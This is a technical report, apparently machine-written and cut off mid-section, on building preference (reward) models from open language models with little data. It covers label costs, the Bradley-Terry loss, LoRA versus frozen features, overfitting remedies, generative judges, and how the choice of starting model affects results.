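# Turning Open Language Models into Preference Models with Little Data: Task-Specific Fine-Tuning and Continued Pre-Training

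## What is a preference model, and how can a language model become one?

A preference model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it so that, of two answers to the same prompt, the one people prefer gets the higher score. Most of the literature calls it a reward model because its score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. It usually starts as a language model. A developer takes an open model (one whose weights anyone can download), replaces the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single score, and trains the result on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer someone preferred.

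*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from its annotator guidelines. The user asks for four actions that increase the emission of oxygen, listed with lower-case letters starting from D. The first answer uses d to g and recommends planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants. The second uses capital letters and includes respiration and exercise, with the mistaken explanation that burning more oxygen releases more of it. The guidelines rate the first answer "much better".

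Nobody could tell from the label alone whether the capitals or the bad biology decided the choice. A preference model has to infer such reasons from patterns across many comparisons, which is why the number of comparisons matters so much. The label is also relative. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. Two wrong answers can still make a useful comparison if one is less wrong.

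Preference models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that became famous with ChatGPT. The textbook Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Second, they collect human comparisons and train a preference model on them. Third, the language model generates answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. A preference model does the scoring because this last step produces far more answers than people could read.

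Preference models have two other common uses that don't need reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, a language model writes N answers to one prompt, the preference model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change. The other use is filtering data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers take existing prompts, sample several answers to each, rank the answers with a preference model, and build a training set from the best.

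All of this depends on comparisons, and human ones are expensive. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, occasionally above ten dollars, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the human price at $1.30 to $1.55, dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by the 39,000 to 45,000 items it yielded. The paper's own machine-made comparisons cost one to two cents each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a lower price for human labels, 10 to 70 cents each, using fewer than 20 trained annotators. Each comparison took ten seconds to five minutes, and the team labeled 2,000 to 3,000 a week for roughly nine months.

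On those figures, ten thousand labels would cost between $1,000 and $15,500, but a dataset of ten thousand comparisons would usually cost more. Banerjee and colleagues' figure covers only the annotators' labour, and one label is rarely enough for a usable comparison, because people disagree and careful projects have several annotators judge each pair. Someone also has to write the instructions, find the annotators and check their work. Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, and he expects the buyer to throw away a good part of the early batches. Language models can do the labelling instead, but Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little systematic bias, while machine labels are consistent but share the biases of the model that made them. A developer who wants human judgement on a particular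 task therefore often has only a small dataset, which in this report means a few hundred to about ten thousand comparisons.

### The routes from one to the other

The developer first chooses a starting model, the language model whose weights the preference model inherits. A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in general text. A chat-tuned model is a pretrained model trained further to follow instructions, and often also on preferences or by reinforcement learning. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B in both forms and named the chat-tuned one Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some developers also publish models from the stages in between. The Allen Institute for AI published Tulu 3 8B after supervised training on example answers, after a round of training on comparisons, and after reinforcement learning, so Malik and colleagues could start from any of the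 three.

The shortest way to turn the starting model into a preference model is task-specific fine-tuning alone. The developer trains the model on labelled comparisons from the target task, usually with the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. Longer methods add a larger training stage before this one.

| Route | Stages after the starting model | What the inserted stage optimises |
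|---|---|---|
| Direct | Task-specific fine-tuning | Nothing inserted |
| With domain pre-training | Next-token training on text from the field, then task-specific fine-tuning | Prediction of the field's text |
| With preference pre-training | Ranking of many cheap comparisons, then task-specific fine-tuning | The order of two answers |

Domain pre-training needs only raw text, such as case law for a model that will judge legal answers. It produces a language model that may know the field's vocabulary and facts better but hasn't been trained to score answers. Preference pre-training needs many comparisons, so it uses ones that are easy to collect, such as forum votes or pairs that a program builds from ordinary text. The resulting model can already score answers, but it may have learned the preferences of people other than those whose judgments it is meant to predict.

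Authors use "continued pre-training" for both stages, though the two have little in common. One could help when the starting model lacks knowledge of the field, and the other when the model can interpret the answers but has been trained on too few judgements of them. Evidence that one works is therefore not evidence that the other does. A developer can also do both in sequence.

A chat-tuned model has already had supervised training on example answers, and often training on preferences, before a developer fine-tunes it on comparisons. Fine-tuning it "directly" therefore means only that the developer added no stage in between. If a study finds that an extra stage helps a pretrained model, the same stage may add little to a chat-tuned model that has already been through a similar one.

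### HelpSteer2 as an example of a small dataset

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of the work behind ten thousand good labels. It has 10,681 prompts with two answers each, while Anthropic's older HH-RLHF dataset has more than 160,000 pairs. Over 95% of the HelpSteer2 prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users posted their conversations, and most of the answers come from Nvidia's own models. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly, for an average of 3.41 annotators per answer. Nvidia and its vendor, Scale AI, excluded about half of the annotations. The team also removed prompts that contained code because the annotators had no programming expertise, but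 a project in a specialised field cannot drop the prompts that require expertise.

Those are ratings of single answers. The annotators had also compared the two answers to each prompt, and HelpSteer2-Preference later released these comparisons. Annotators marked one answer as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They could declare both answers invalid but could not declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look harder at small differences. For each pair, the team averaged the three most similar judgements. It dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three lay far apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 comparisons, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

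The filtering raised agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, from 0.489 for the raw judgements to 0.878 at the end. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Part of the rise is automatic, because the filtering removed comparisons on which annotators disagreed. The remaining comparisons give a clean signal to train on, but they are also easier to judge than the pairs a preference model will see in use.

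### How to tell whether a preference model is any good

The usual yardstick is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. For a test set $D$ of prompts $x$ with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and a model that assigns scores $R(x, y)$, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[R(x, y_c) > R(x, y_r)\right].$$

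Accuracy depends only on whether the model scores the right answer higher, not on the size of the gap. Guessing gives 50%, but the highest achievable accuracy varies between tests. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that older test sets of human labels have a ceiling of 60 to 70% because the annotators themselves disagree. An accuracy of 68% could therefore be close to the best possible on one test and poor on another.

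Four public tests come up again and again in this field:

- RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons in ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Its makers looked for pairs with a checkable reason why one answer is better, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact.
- RewardBench 2 sets one right answer against three wrong ones, so that guessing earns only 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and keeping to the question, plus a set of questions with several equally good answers ("Name a color of the rainbow").
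- RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tests whether a preference model notices small errors and ignores style. In one pair the only difference is that Schrödinger's cat illustrates "superposition" in the right answer and "entanglement" in the wrong one. Longer and more heavily formatted versions of both answers then show whether presentation can outweigh the error.
- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, comes from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. One half consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, which programs have checked for correctness.

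Any score on such a test is an estimate from a sample, and small samples give rough estimates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the 95% interval as 1.96 standard errors either way. For 75% accuracy on 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 1000}$, or 1.37 percentage points, and the interval is about 2.7 points either way, so a one-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. At the same accuracy, the interval widens to 4.5 points either way on the 352 validation comparisons of HelpSteer2-Preference, and to 6.7 on the 160 prompts for precise instruction following in RewardBench 2. Narrowing it to one point either way takes about 7,200 comparisons.

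When two models are tested on the same items, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between them on each item. The same items tend to be hard for both models, and taking the difference cancels out that shared difficulty, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose one model scores 76% and another 75% on the same 1,000 comparisons, and they disagree on 100 of them, with the first right on 55 and the second on 45. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives an interval of 3.8 points either side of the one-point gap. The paired calculation narrows this to about 2 points either side, though the second model could still be the better one.

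Treating related test items as independent makes a score look more certain than it is. RM-Bench, for example, turns each prompt into nine comparisons by crossing three styles of right answer with three of wrong answer, and a preference model that misses the error in one comparison will often miss it in the others. None of these formulas accounts for randomness in training either, since the same recipe with a different random seed produces a somewhat different model.

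Published comparisons rarely include any of this. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, complains that researchers usually report one accuracy per model and call the higher one better, although a two-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

A last source of confusion is the percent sign. If accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, the gain is 7 percentage points, or 10% in relative terms, because 7 is a tenth of 70. Several papers report the relative figure, which is always the larger of the two and grows as the baseline shrinks. A gain of five points is a relative gain of 10% from a baseline of 50%, but only 5.6% from 90%. Readers can't tell from the percent sign alone which figure an author means. The HelpSteer2 paper reports a difference of "9.7%" between scores of 79.1 and 88.8, which is a gap of 9.7 points and a relative gain of 12.3%.

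## How does fine-tuning on pairwise comparisons work, step by step?

Fine-tuning repeats the same short procedure for each comparison in the dataset. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a comparison. The prompt asks what mitochondria do in a cell. The preferred answer calls them the powerhouses of the cell, which generate energy through respiration. The rejected answer is longer and wrongly claims that mitochondria translate messenger RNA into proteins, which is the job of ribosomes.

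### From two texts to two scores

A program first joins the prompt and the preferred answer into one text, splits it into tokens, and adds a special token to mark the end. Because answers differ in length, the program adds padding tokens to the shorter sequences so they all fit in one batch. Small mistakes in these steps can ruin a model. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts and listed more than 20 such details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They advise against the common practice of using the same token for the ending and the padding. Their code finds the end of an answer by going back one place from the first padding token, so with a shared token it would land on the last word instead.

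The tokens then pass through the layers of the starting model. For each token, the last layer produces a hidden state, a list of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). These models process text from left to right, so only the final token's hidden state depends on the whole prompt and answer.

In a language model, an output layer turns that hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary. The developer removes this layer and puts in a matrix with $d$ rows and a single column, often called the scalar head or reward head. The score is the product of the two:

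$$r(x, y) = h(x, y)\, w$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the final hidden state for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $w$ is the new column of weights. Llama 3.1 8B gets 4,096 new weights in addition to its eight billion pretrained ones. Huang and colleagues drew the new weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, so the first scores are arbitrary. A score can be computed at every token, but training uses only the one at the end token, so the earlier scores are meaningless. In an example from a trained model, the scores along a summary ran from −4.87 at the first word to 0.65 at the end token.

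The program repeats these steps for the rejected answer with the same weights, scoring each answer separately. RM-Mistral-7B, a finished preference model, gives the two mitochondria answers scores of 1.23 and −0.92.

### The loss and its gradient

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests, turns two scores into a probability. With $r_c$ for the score of the preferred (chosen) answer and $r_r$ for that of the rejected one, it is

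$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label. Writing $\Delta = r_c - r_r$ for the score gap, $L = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$. Because the derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, the derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\frac{\sigma(\Delta)\,(1 - \sigma(\Delta))}{\sigma(\Delta)} = \sigma(\Delta) - 1,$$

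and the chain rule gives the gradient for all the weights $\theta$ that the developer trains:

$$\nabla_\theta L = (\sigma(\Delta) - 1)\,\nabla_\theta (r_c - r_r).$$

An optimiser moves the weights against this gradient, which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other answer's. The factor in front scales each comparison's contribution to the update.

| Score gap | Probability of the label | Loss | Gradient size |
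|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.513 | 0.401 |
| 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

At a gap of 0.4, the model gives the label a probability of 0.599, and the gradient is still about 40% of its maximum. At a gap of 2.0, it is down to 12%. The top row shows that the gradient is larger when the model has the order wrong than when the two scores are similar, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as largest when the scores are similar. A large gradient is useful when the model is wrong and the label is right, but it also means that a wrong label has the most effect once the model has learned to rank such answers correctly.

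The optimiser averages the gradients over a batch of comparisons before each update. Huang and colleagues went through their 92,858 comparisons once in batches of 64, which took about 1,450 updates.

The other factor, $\nabla_\theta(r_c - r_r)$, can keep the update small even when the model ranks a pair wrongly. For the new layer, it equals $h_c - h_r$, the difference between the two hidden states. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, point out that two answers that differ by a single logical slip have nearly the same hidden state, so comparing them barely changes the weights. Among comparisons with almost equal score gaps, they found that gradients grew steadily with the distance between the hidden states. On RewardBench, the reasoning comparisons had the closest hidden states and the smallest gradients.

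Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each comparison's loss by the average distance in recent batches divided by the distance for that comparison. It raised accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5%. They trained on 80,000 comparisons, so the gain on a small dataset is unknown, but the problem probably also arises when experts choose between answers that differ in one figure or citation.

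### Why only score differences count

Adding 10 to the scores of both mitochondria answers does not change the gap between them, so the probability, the loss and the gradient also stay the same. This holds even if the number added, $c(x)$, differs for every prompt, making the score $r(x,y) + c(x)$. Comparisons within a prompt therefore determine only the differences between scores for that prompt. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

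This problem affects developers who filter a training set by keeping every answer above a fixed score, but not best-of-N, which only ranks answers to the same prompt. Mintlify's *reward trainer*, a copy of the documentation for a widely used training library, lists an optional loss term that pulls the average score towards zero, with a recommended weight of 0.01. The term fixes the scale by convention but adds no information about which prompts received better answers.

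Preference data usually contain too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each answer. Chatbot Arena could easily score 130 models because it had more than 1.7 million votes, over 26,000 per model, but preference data usually contain each answer only once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, recall that estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. If each answer appears once, 10,000 comparisons contain 20,000 answers, and scoring those would take roughly 200,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. Even with enough comparisons, separate scores could not be used to predict the score of a new answer.

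The way out is to make the score a function of the answer's features. If the function is linear, the whole problem becomes logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, an extension of Bradley-Terry that dates from 1973. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on fixed features also converges to the true preference probabilities, and hence to the true score differences. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error shrinks with the number of comparisons $n$ as

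$$n^{-s/(s+d)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $s$ grows with the smoothness of the true scoring function. This is reassuring in principle and almost empty in practice. With $s = 10$ and $d = 4{,}096$, halving the bound would take about $10^{123}$ times as many comparisons. If a few thousand suffice, the reason must be something the theorem does not assume, most plausibly that the starting model's features already separate good answers from bad ones along a few simple directions.

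Sun and colleagues also question whether Bradley-Terry is necessary. Choosing the best answer requires only ranking the answers correctly, so they trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether each answer, taken separately, was a winner or a loser, and used its output as the score. Across more than 12,000 training runs, with 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, the classifier generally did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. They trained small models on fixed features and took their labels from another preference model, with noise added, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning a whole language model on human choices.

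The same experiments tested comparisons between answers to different prompts, which would determine the unknown $c(x)$. These comparisons helped most when the two answers to a single prompt were about equally good. A program can compare any two scores, but a person may struggle to say whether a good limerick is better than a good explanation of mitochondria.

### Training all the weights, a few, or only the new layer

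Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. It needs the most memory, because the usual optimiser stores two running averages for each weight it trains. It also makes it easiest for the model to memorise a small dataset.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. As *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) sets out, each chosen weight matrix $W$, of size $d_1 \times d_2$, becomes

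$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has size $d_1 \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times d_2$. The rank $r$ is small, often between 8 and 64. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 1.6%. The correction can change the matrix in at most 32 independent directions. $B$ normally starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

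The restriction doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports research by Thinking Machines Lab in which a well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives a rule of thumb from the same company: LoRA works well if it has at least as many trainable weights as the training answers have tokens. Ten thousand comparisons with two 300-token answers each contain six million answer tokens. A rank of 16 on all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B gives about 42 million trainable weights, so a small dataset is well within its capacity. The rule probably overestimates how many weights are needed here, because it comes from training on whole texts and a comparison adds only one binary label.

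Baseten (2025), which sells model hosting, trained on 1,000 to 30,000 examples and found that most LoRA ranks matched full fine-tuning throughout, while ranks 1 and 4 showed limits. However, *Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2024) found LoRA slow to generalise and unstable across random seeds when the training data covered few tasks, and recommended full fine-tuning in that case.

None of those experiments trained preference models, but *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) did, using models of only 150 and 400 million weights. A variant of LoRA clearly beat full fine-tuning on the reasoning task, though the paper doesn't separate its effect from that of the other settings. Overall, LoRA looks like a sensible default for a few thousand comparisons, provided the developer tries several seeds. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two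 methods leave very different structure in the weight matrices, so two models with equal accuracy on one test could still differ on unfamiliar prompts.

Training takes the least computation when the developer freezes the entire starting model and trains only the new layer. The developer computes each hidden state once, stores it, and fits a small model to the stored numbers. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) recommends this approach for research because it needs no graphics processor and gives more consistent results from run to run.

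Frozen features contain a good deal of information about answer quality. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) fitted linear classifiers to the final hidden state of models that were shown both answers. The classifiers reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 0.8 on a set of human judgements, better than prompting the same models for a verdict. The last layer isn't always the best choice, and *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) attaches its linear head to an intermediate layer instead.

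Still, fine-tuning improves the features. Huo and colleagues froze various models and trained a linear classifier on each to detect harmful answers. Accuracy was 80.4% with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and 86.5% and 90.9% with two preference models built from Llama 3.1 8B.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares frozen features with LoRA. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small chat-tuned model, on comparisons from a public collection called Unified-Feedback. They tested on held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback and on two sets from elsewhere. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent and includes a regularised version that keeps the next-token layer during training.

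| Training comparisons | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | New layers only | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | LoRA | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | LoRA, regularised | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 400,000 | New layers only | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | LoRA | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | LoRA, regularised | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With frozen features, training on fifty times as many comparisons raised accuracy on Unified-Feedback by only 1.6 points, because the features themselves limited accuracy. With 8,000 comparisons, LoRA was already 3.9 points more accurate than training on frozen features, a reliable difference on a test of 8,000 items.

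At this size, the frozen model did better on HHH-Alignment, and the two models were level on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues stress the frozen model's advantage on unfamiliar data, but the 3.7-point gap on HHH-Alignment could easily be chance. That test has only 221 comparisons, so an accuracy near 67% is uncertain by about six points either way. The case for freezing everything therefore rests mostly on compute savings and stability, at least for a starting model this small.

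### How a small dataset is overfitted, and what helps

The Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero, so even after the model ranks every training comparison correctly, it can still lower the loss by widening the score gaps, using any feature that helps. If the preferred answers in a small dataset happen to be longer, the model can learn to score longer answers higher. Wrong labels make this worse. When the model scores the better answer 2.0 higher, a mislabelled comparison produces a gradient more than seven times as large as a correctly labelled one (0.881 against 0.119), and the model can fit it only by memorising something peculiar to that pair.

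The new layer's weights, $w$, start out random, and the gradient that flows back into the starting model passes through them. The first updates therefore distort good features to fit an arbitrary direction. Yang and colleagues take this explanation from earlier work on image models and offer it as the reason fine-tuning can harm performance on unfamiliar data.

A low learning rate limits the damage. Huang and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for every model size. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues fine-tuned 40 models on HelpSteer2-Preference and tried ten learning rates for each, from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$. They made one pass through the data in batches of 64, saved the model every 20 updates, and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy.

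Choosing a saved version in this way is a form of early stopping, which is less reliable on small datasets. One pass through 6,766 comparisons takes 106 updates, so ten learning rates yield some 50 candidates for each starting model. On a validation set of only 352 comparisons, the best of 50 candidates will look better than it really is, and only a separate test set can show its true accuracy. Yang and colleagues held out 1% of their training data to decide when to stop, and found that the loss on it stopped improving during the second pass. With 8,000 comparisons, 1% would be just 80, too few to judge when to stop. A developer with little data has to hold out a larger share or rotate the held-out part through the dataset.

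These setups use little or no dropout, a standard defence against overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training. Huang and colleagues disabled it to keep the model's outputs reproducible, and the training library in Mintlify's copy also disables it by default. Yang and colleagues used a dropout rate of 5% within LoRA.

Other remedies change the loss. Label smoothing treats each label as having, say, a 10% chance of being wrong:

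$$L = -0.9 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.1 \log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

This loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is about 2.2, so widening the gap further does not reduce it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, using this loss improved results on some datasets and worsened them on others. Averaging three models trained with different seeds helped more reliably but took three times the compute.

Their own method works better than either. It keeps the next-token layer beside the new scoring layer, so that both use the same hidden states, and trains the two together:

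$$L_{\text{total}} = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_c \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi(y_c \mid x)$ is the probability that the next-token layer assigns to the preferred answer. The extra term rewards the model for remaining able to write that answer, which it can't do if learning to score has damaged its features. The defaults are $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The method needs no additional data. Developers who train on very large sets of cheap comparisons sometimes add a similar term.

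As the table shows, this raised accuracy at 8,000 comparisons by 2.9 points on Unified-Feedback and by 2.1 and 6.8 points on the other two sets. It also helped a larger model, Mistral 7B. With 40,000 comparisons, that model's average on RewardBench rose from 68.2 to 78.3, about two points above what plain training achieved with 400,000. Accuracy on unfamiliar data fell when the weight $\alpha$ was as high as 0.1. When Yang and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with general pre-training text, the method worked equally well with 400,000 comparisons but less well with 40,000, perhaps because the preferred answers also adapt the model to the kind of text it will score.

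A more recent paper, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), supports the underlying idea. It studies preference models that learn from a weaker model's labels, and proposes ANCHOR, a method that keeps the features close to those of the starting model. When the trained models were frozen and the same linear classifier was fitted to each, ANCHOR's features gave 4.1 points more accuracy than those from ordinary training on the dataset used for training, and 4.9 and 0.9 points more on two others.

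### Predicting ratings

Some datasets, such as HelpSteer2 with its five ratings from 0 to 4, score each answer on its own. A regression model predicts those numbers. Its new layer has $n$ columns, one for each attribute, and its loss is the mean squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert h(x,y)\,W - a \rVert^2,$$

where $a$ is the list of human ratings. If people gave an answer 3, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and the model predicts 2.5, 3.5, 4, 2 and 1, the squared errors are 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 and 1, and the loss is 0.3.

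To rank answers, the developer must merge the five predictions into one score. Ahrabian and colleagues searched a grid of weights in steps of 0.05 for the combination that ordered the most validation comparisons correctly. So even this design needs some comparisons, though far fewer, because only the five weights are left to fit.

Ratings carry more information than choices. Each answer gets five numbers on a fixed scale, so scores are comparable across prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry scores. A developer can later change how much each number counts, for example to penalise verbosity, without retraining. However, annotators must agree on what a 3 means. Ahrabian and colleagues note that regression models have topped the RewardBench ranking several times but that Bradley-Terry models remain more popular.

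### Judges that write a verdict

A generative judge keeps the next-token layer and has no scoring layer. It takes the prompt and both answers together and writes its decision as text. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains such judges, with up to 32 billion weights, to reason at length before they decide. The judges receive instructions to compare the answers on criteria such as accuracy, helpfulness and level of detail, and not to favour an answer for its length or position. They must end their output with the name of one of the two assistants in a box, and may not declare a tie.

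Training uses reinforcement learning, with no written example arguments for the judge to imitate. The judge earns a reward of +1 if the boxed name matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several verdicts on the same comparison and compares each verdict's reward with the group's average. It then makes the reasoning behind verdicts with above-average rewards more likely. If all the sampled verdicts agree, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

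To measure what the reasoning contributes, the paper also tests DirectJudge, which is trained from the same starting models and data but gives its verdict without reasoning first. At 32 billion weights, reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category from 90.9% to 98.3% but lowered it on difficult chat from 85.1% to 81.1%. The overall average rose only from 90.4% to 91.2%. Reasoning evidently helps when the answer can be checked, and can hurt when the choice is closer to a matter of taste.

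An ordinary scoring model with 27 billion parameters scored 94.3% on RewardBench, higher than the 32-billion-parameter judge. But the judge was better at picking a correct answer from 32 candidates. Averaged over three sets of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, its pick was correct 77.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the scoring model.

The judge compares only two answers at a time, so picking the best of 32 takes a series of comparisons. A knockout tournament needs 31. A full round robin, with the results converted into ratings as in chess, needs 496 and was only slightly more accurate in a test with eight answers per question. The judge must write a long argument for each comparison, whereas a scoring model processes each answer once and generates no text.

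*Reward Reasoning Model* used about 420,000 comparisons, far more than a small dataset would contain. Programs produced many of them by checking answers to questions with known solutions, and the starting models had already learned to reason step by step. The gains therefore don't show how well this kind of judge would learn from a few thousand human choices.

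## Should training start from a pretrained model or a chat-tuned one?

In published tests, starting from the chat-tuned model worked better. With Llama 3.1 8B, preference models trained from the chat-tuned version scored eight to ten points higher than those trained from the pretrained version. But the evidence comes from only two studies, and their results conflict on whether the later stages of chat tuning help or hurt. The starting model also affects which answers the finished preference model favours, and training on a small dataset does little to change that.

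### Forty starting models and one small dataset

In December 2024, about half of the 30 best-ranked preference models on RewardBench were built on Meta's Llama 3 family. Ahrabian and colleagues doubted that Llama was always the best choice and tested 40 chat-tuned models from ten publishers. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 10.3 billion parameters, the largest size their cluster could train. They made two preference models from each, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference and a regression model trained on the ratings in HelpSteer2. They searched for a learning rate separately for each starting model, so that no model would do worse just because a shared rate didn't suit it. The experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours.

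Llama was a decent choice but never the best in its size group. With regression, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 88.1 on RewardBench and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B scored 86.5, against 83.2 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The paper reports a gain of 3% to 14% from switching away from Llama, which its tables show to be percentage points. The largest gain was among the smallest models under the Bradley-Terry loss, where Gemma 2 2B scored 69.9 and Llama 3.2 1B scored 55.6. The Gemma model has twice as many parameters, so size probably explains part of that gain.

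The team compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with five chat-tuned models built from it. Three are the versions of Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and after reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate preference model. The other two chat-tuned models are Meta's Instruct model and Hermes 3, which Nous Research made with SFT and DPO. The table gives each model's accuracy in the four RewardBench categories and the average of the four.

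| Category | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Hermes 3 8B | Tulu 3 8B after SFT | Tulu 3 8B after DPO | Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.9 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 93.3 |
| Chat Hard | 53.7 | 68.2 | 71.3 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 64.7 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 82.3 | 83.5 |
| Reasoning | 79.1 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 85.8 | 80.1 | 78.5 |
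| Score | 72.9 | 83.2 | 81.1 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 80.2 |

All five chat-tuned models beat the pretrained one, by 7.3 to 11.3 points. The 15.5% gain the paper reports for supervised fine-tuning is relative. Scores in the Chat category barely changed, since the pretrained model already got 94% of those comparisons right. About four fifths of the gain from supervised fine-tuning came from Safety and Chat Hard, the category in which a worse answer often looks good on the surface. The pretrained model did little better than chance on Chat Hard.

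With a gap this large, a fair test of continued pre-training needs a chat-tuned model among its baselines.

### Why chat tuning might help, and why its later stages might hurt

Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that Safety and Chat Hard improve because chat tuning includes many examples of safe behaviour and complex conversation. This fits the pattern across categories for Llama. If it were the full explanation, safety should also improve in other model families, but it does not in the Qwen2.5 tests described below.

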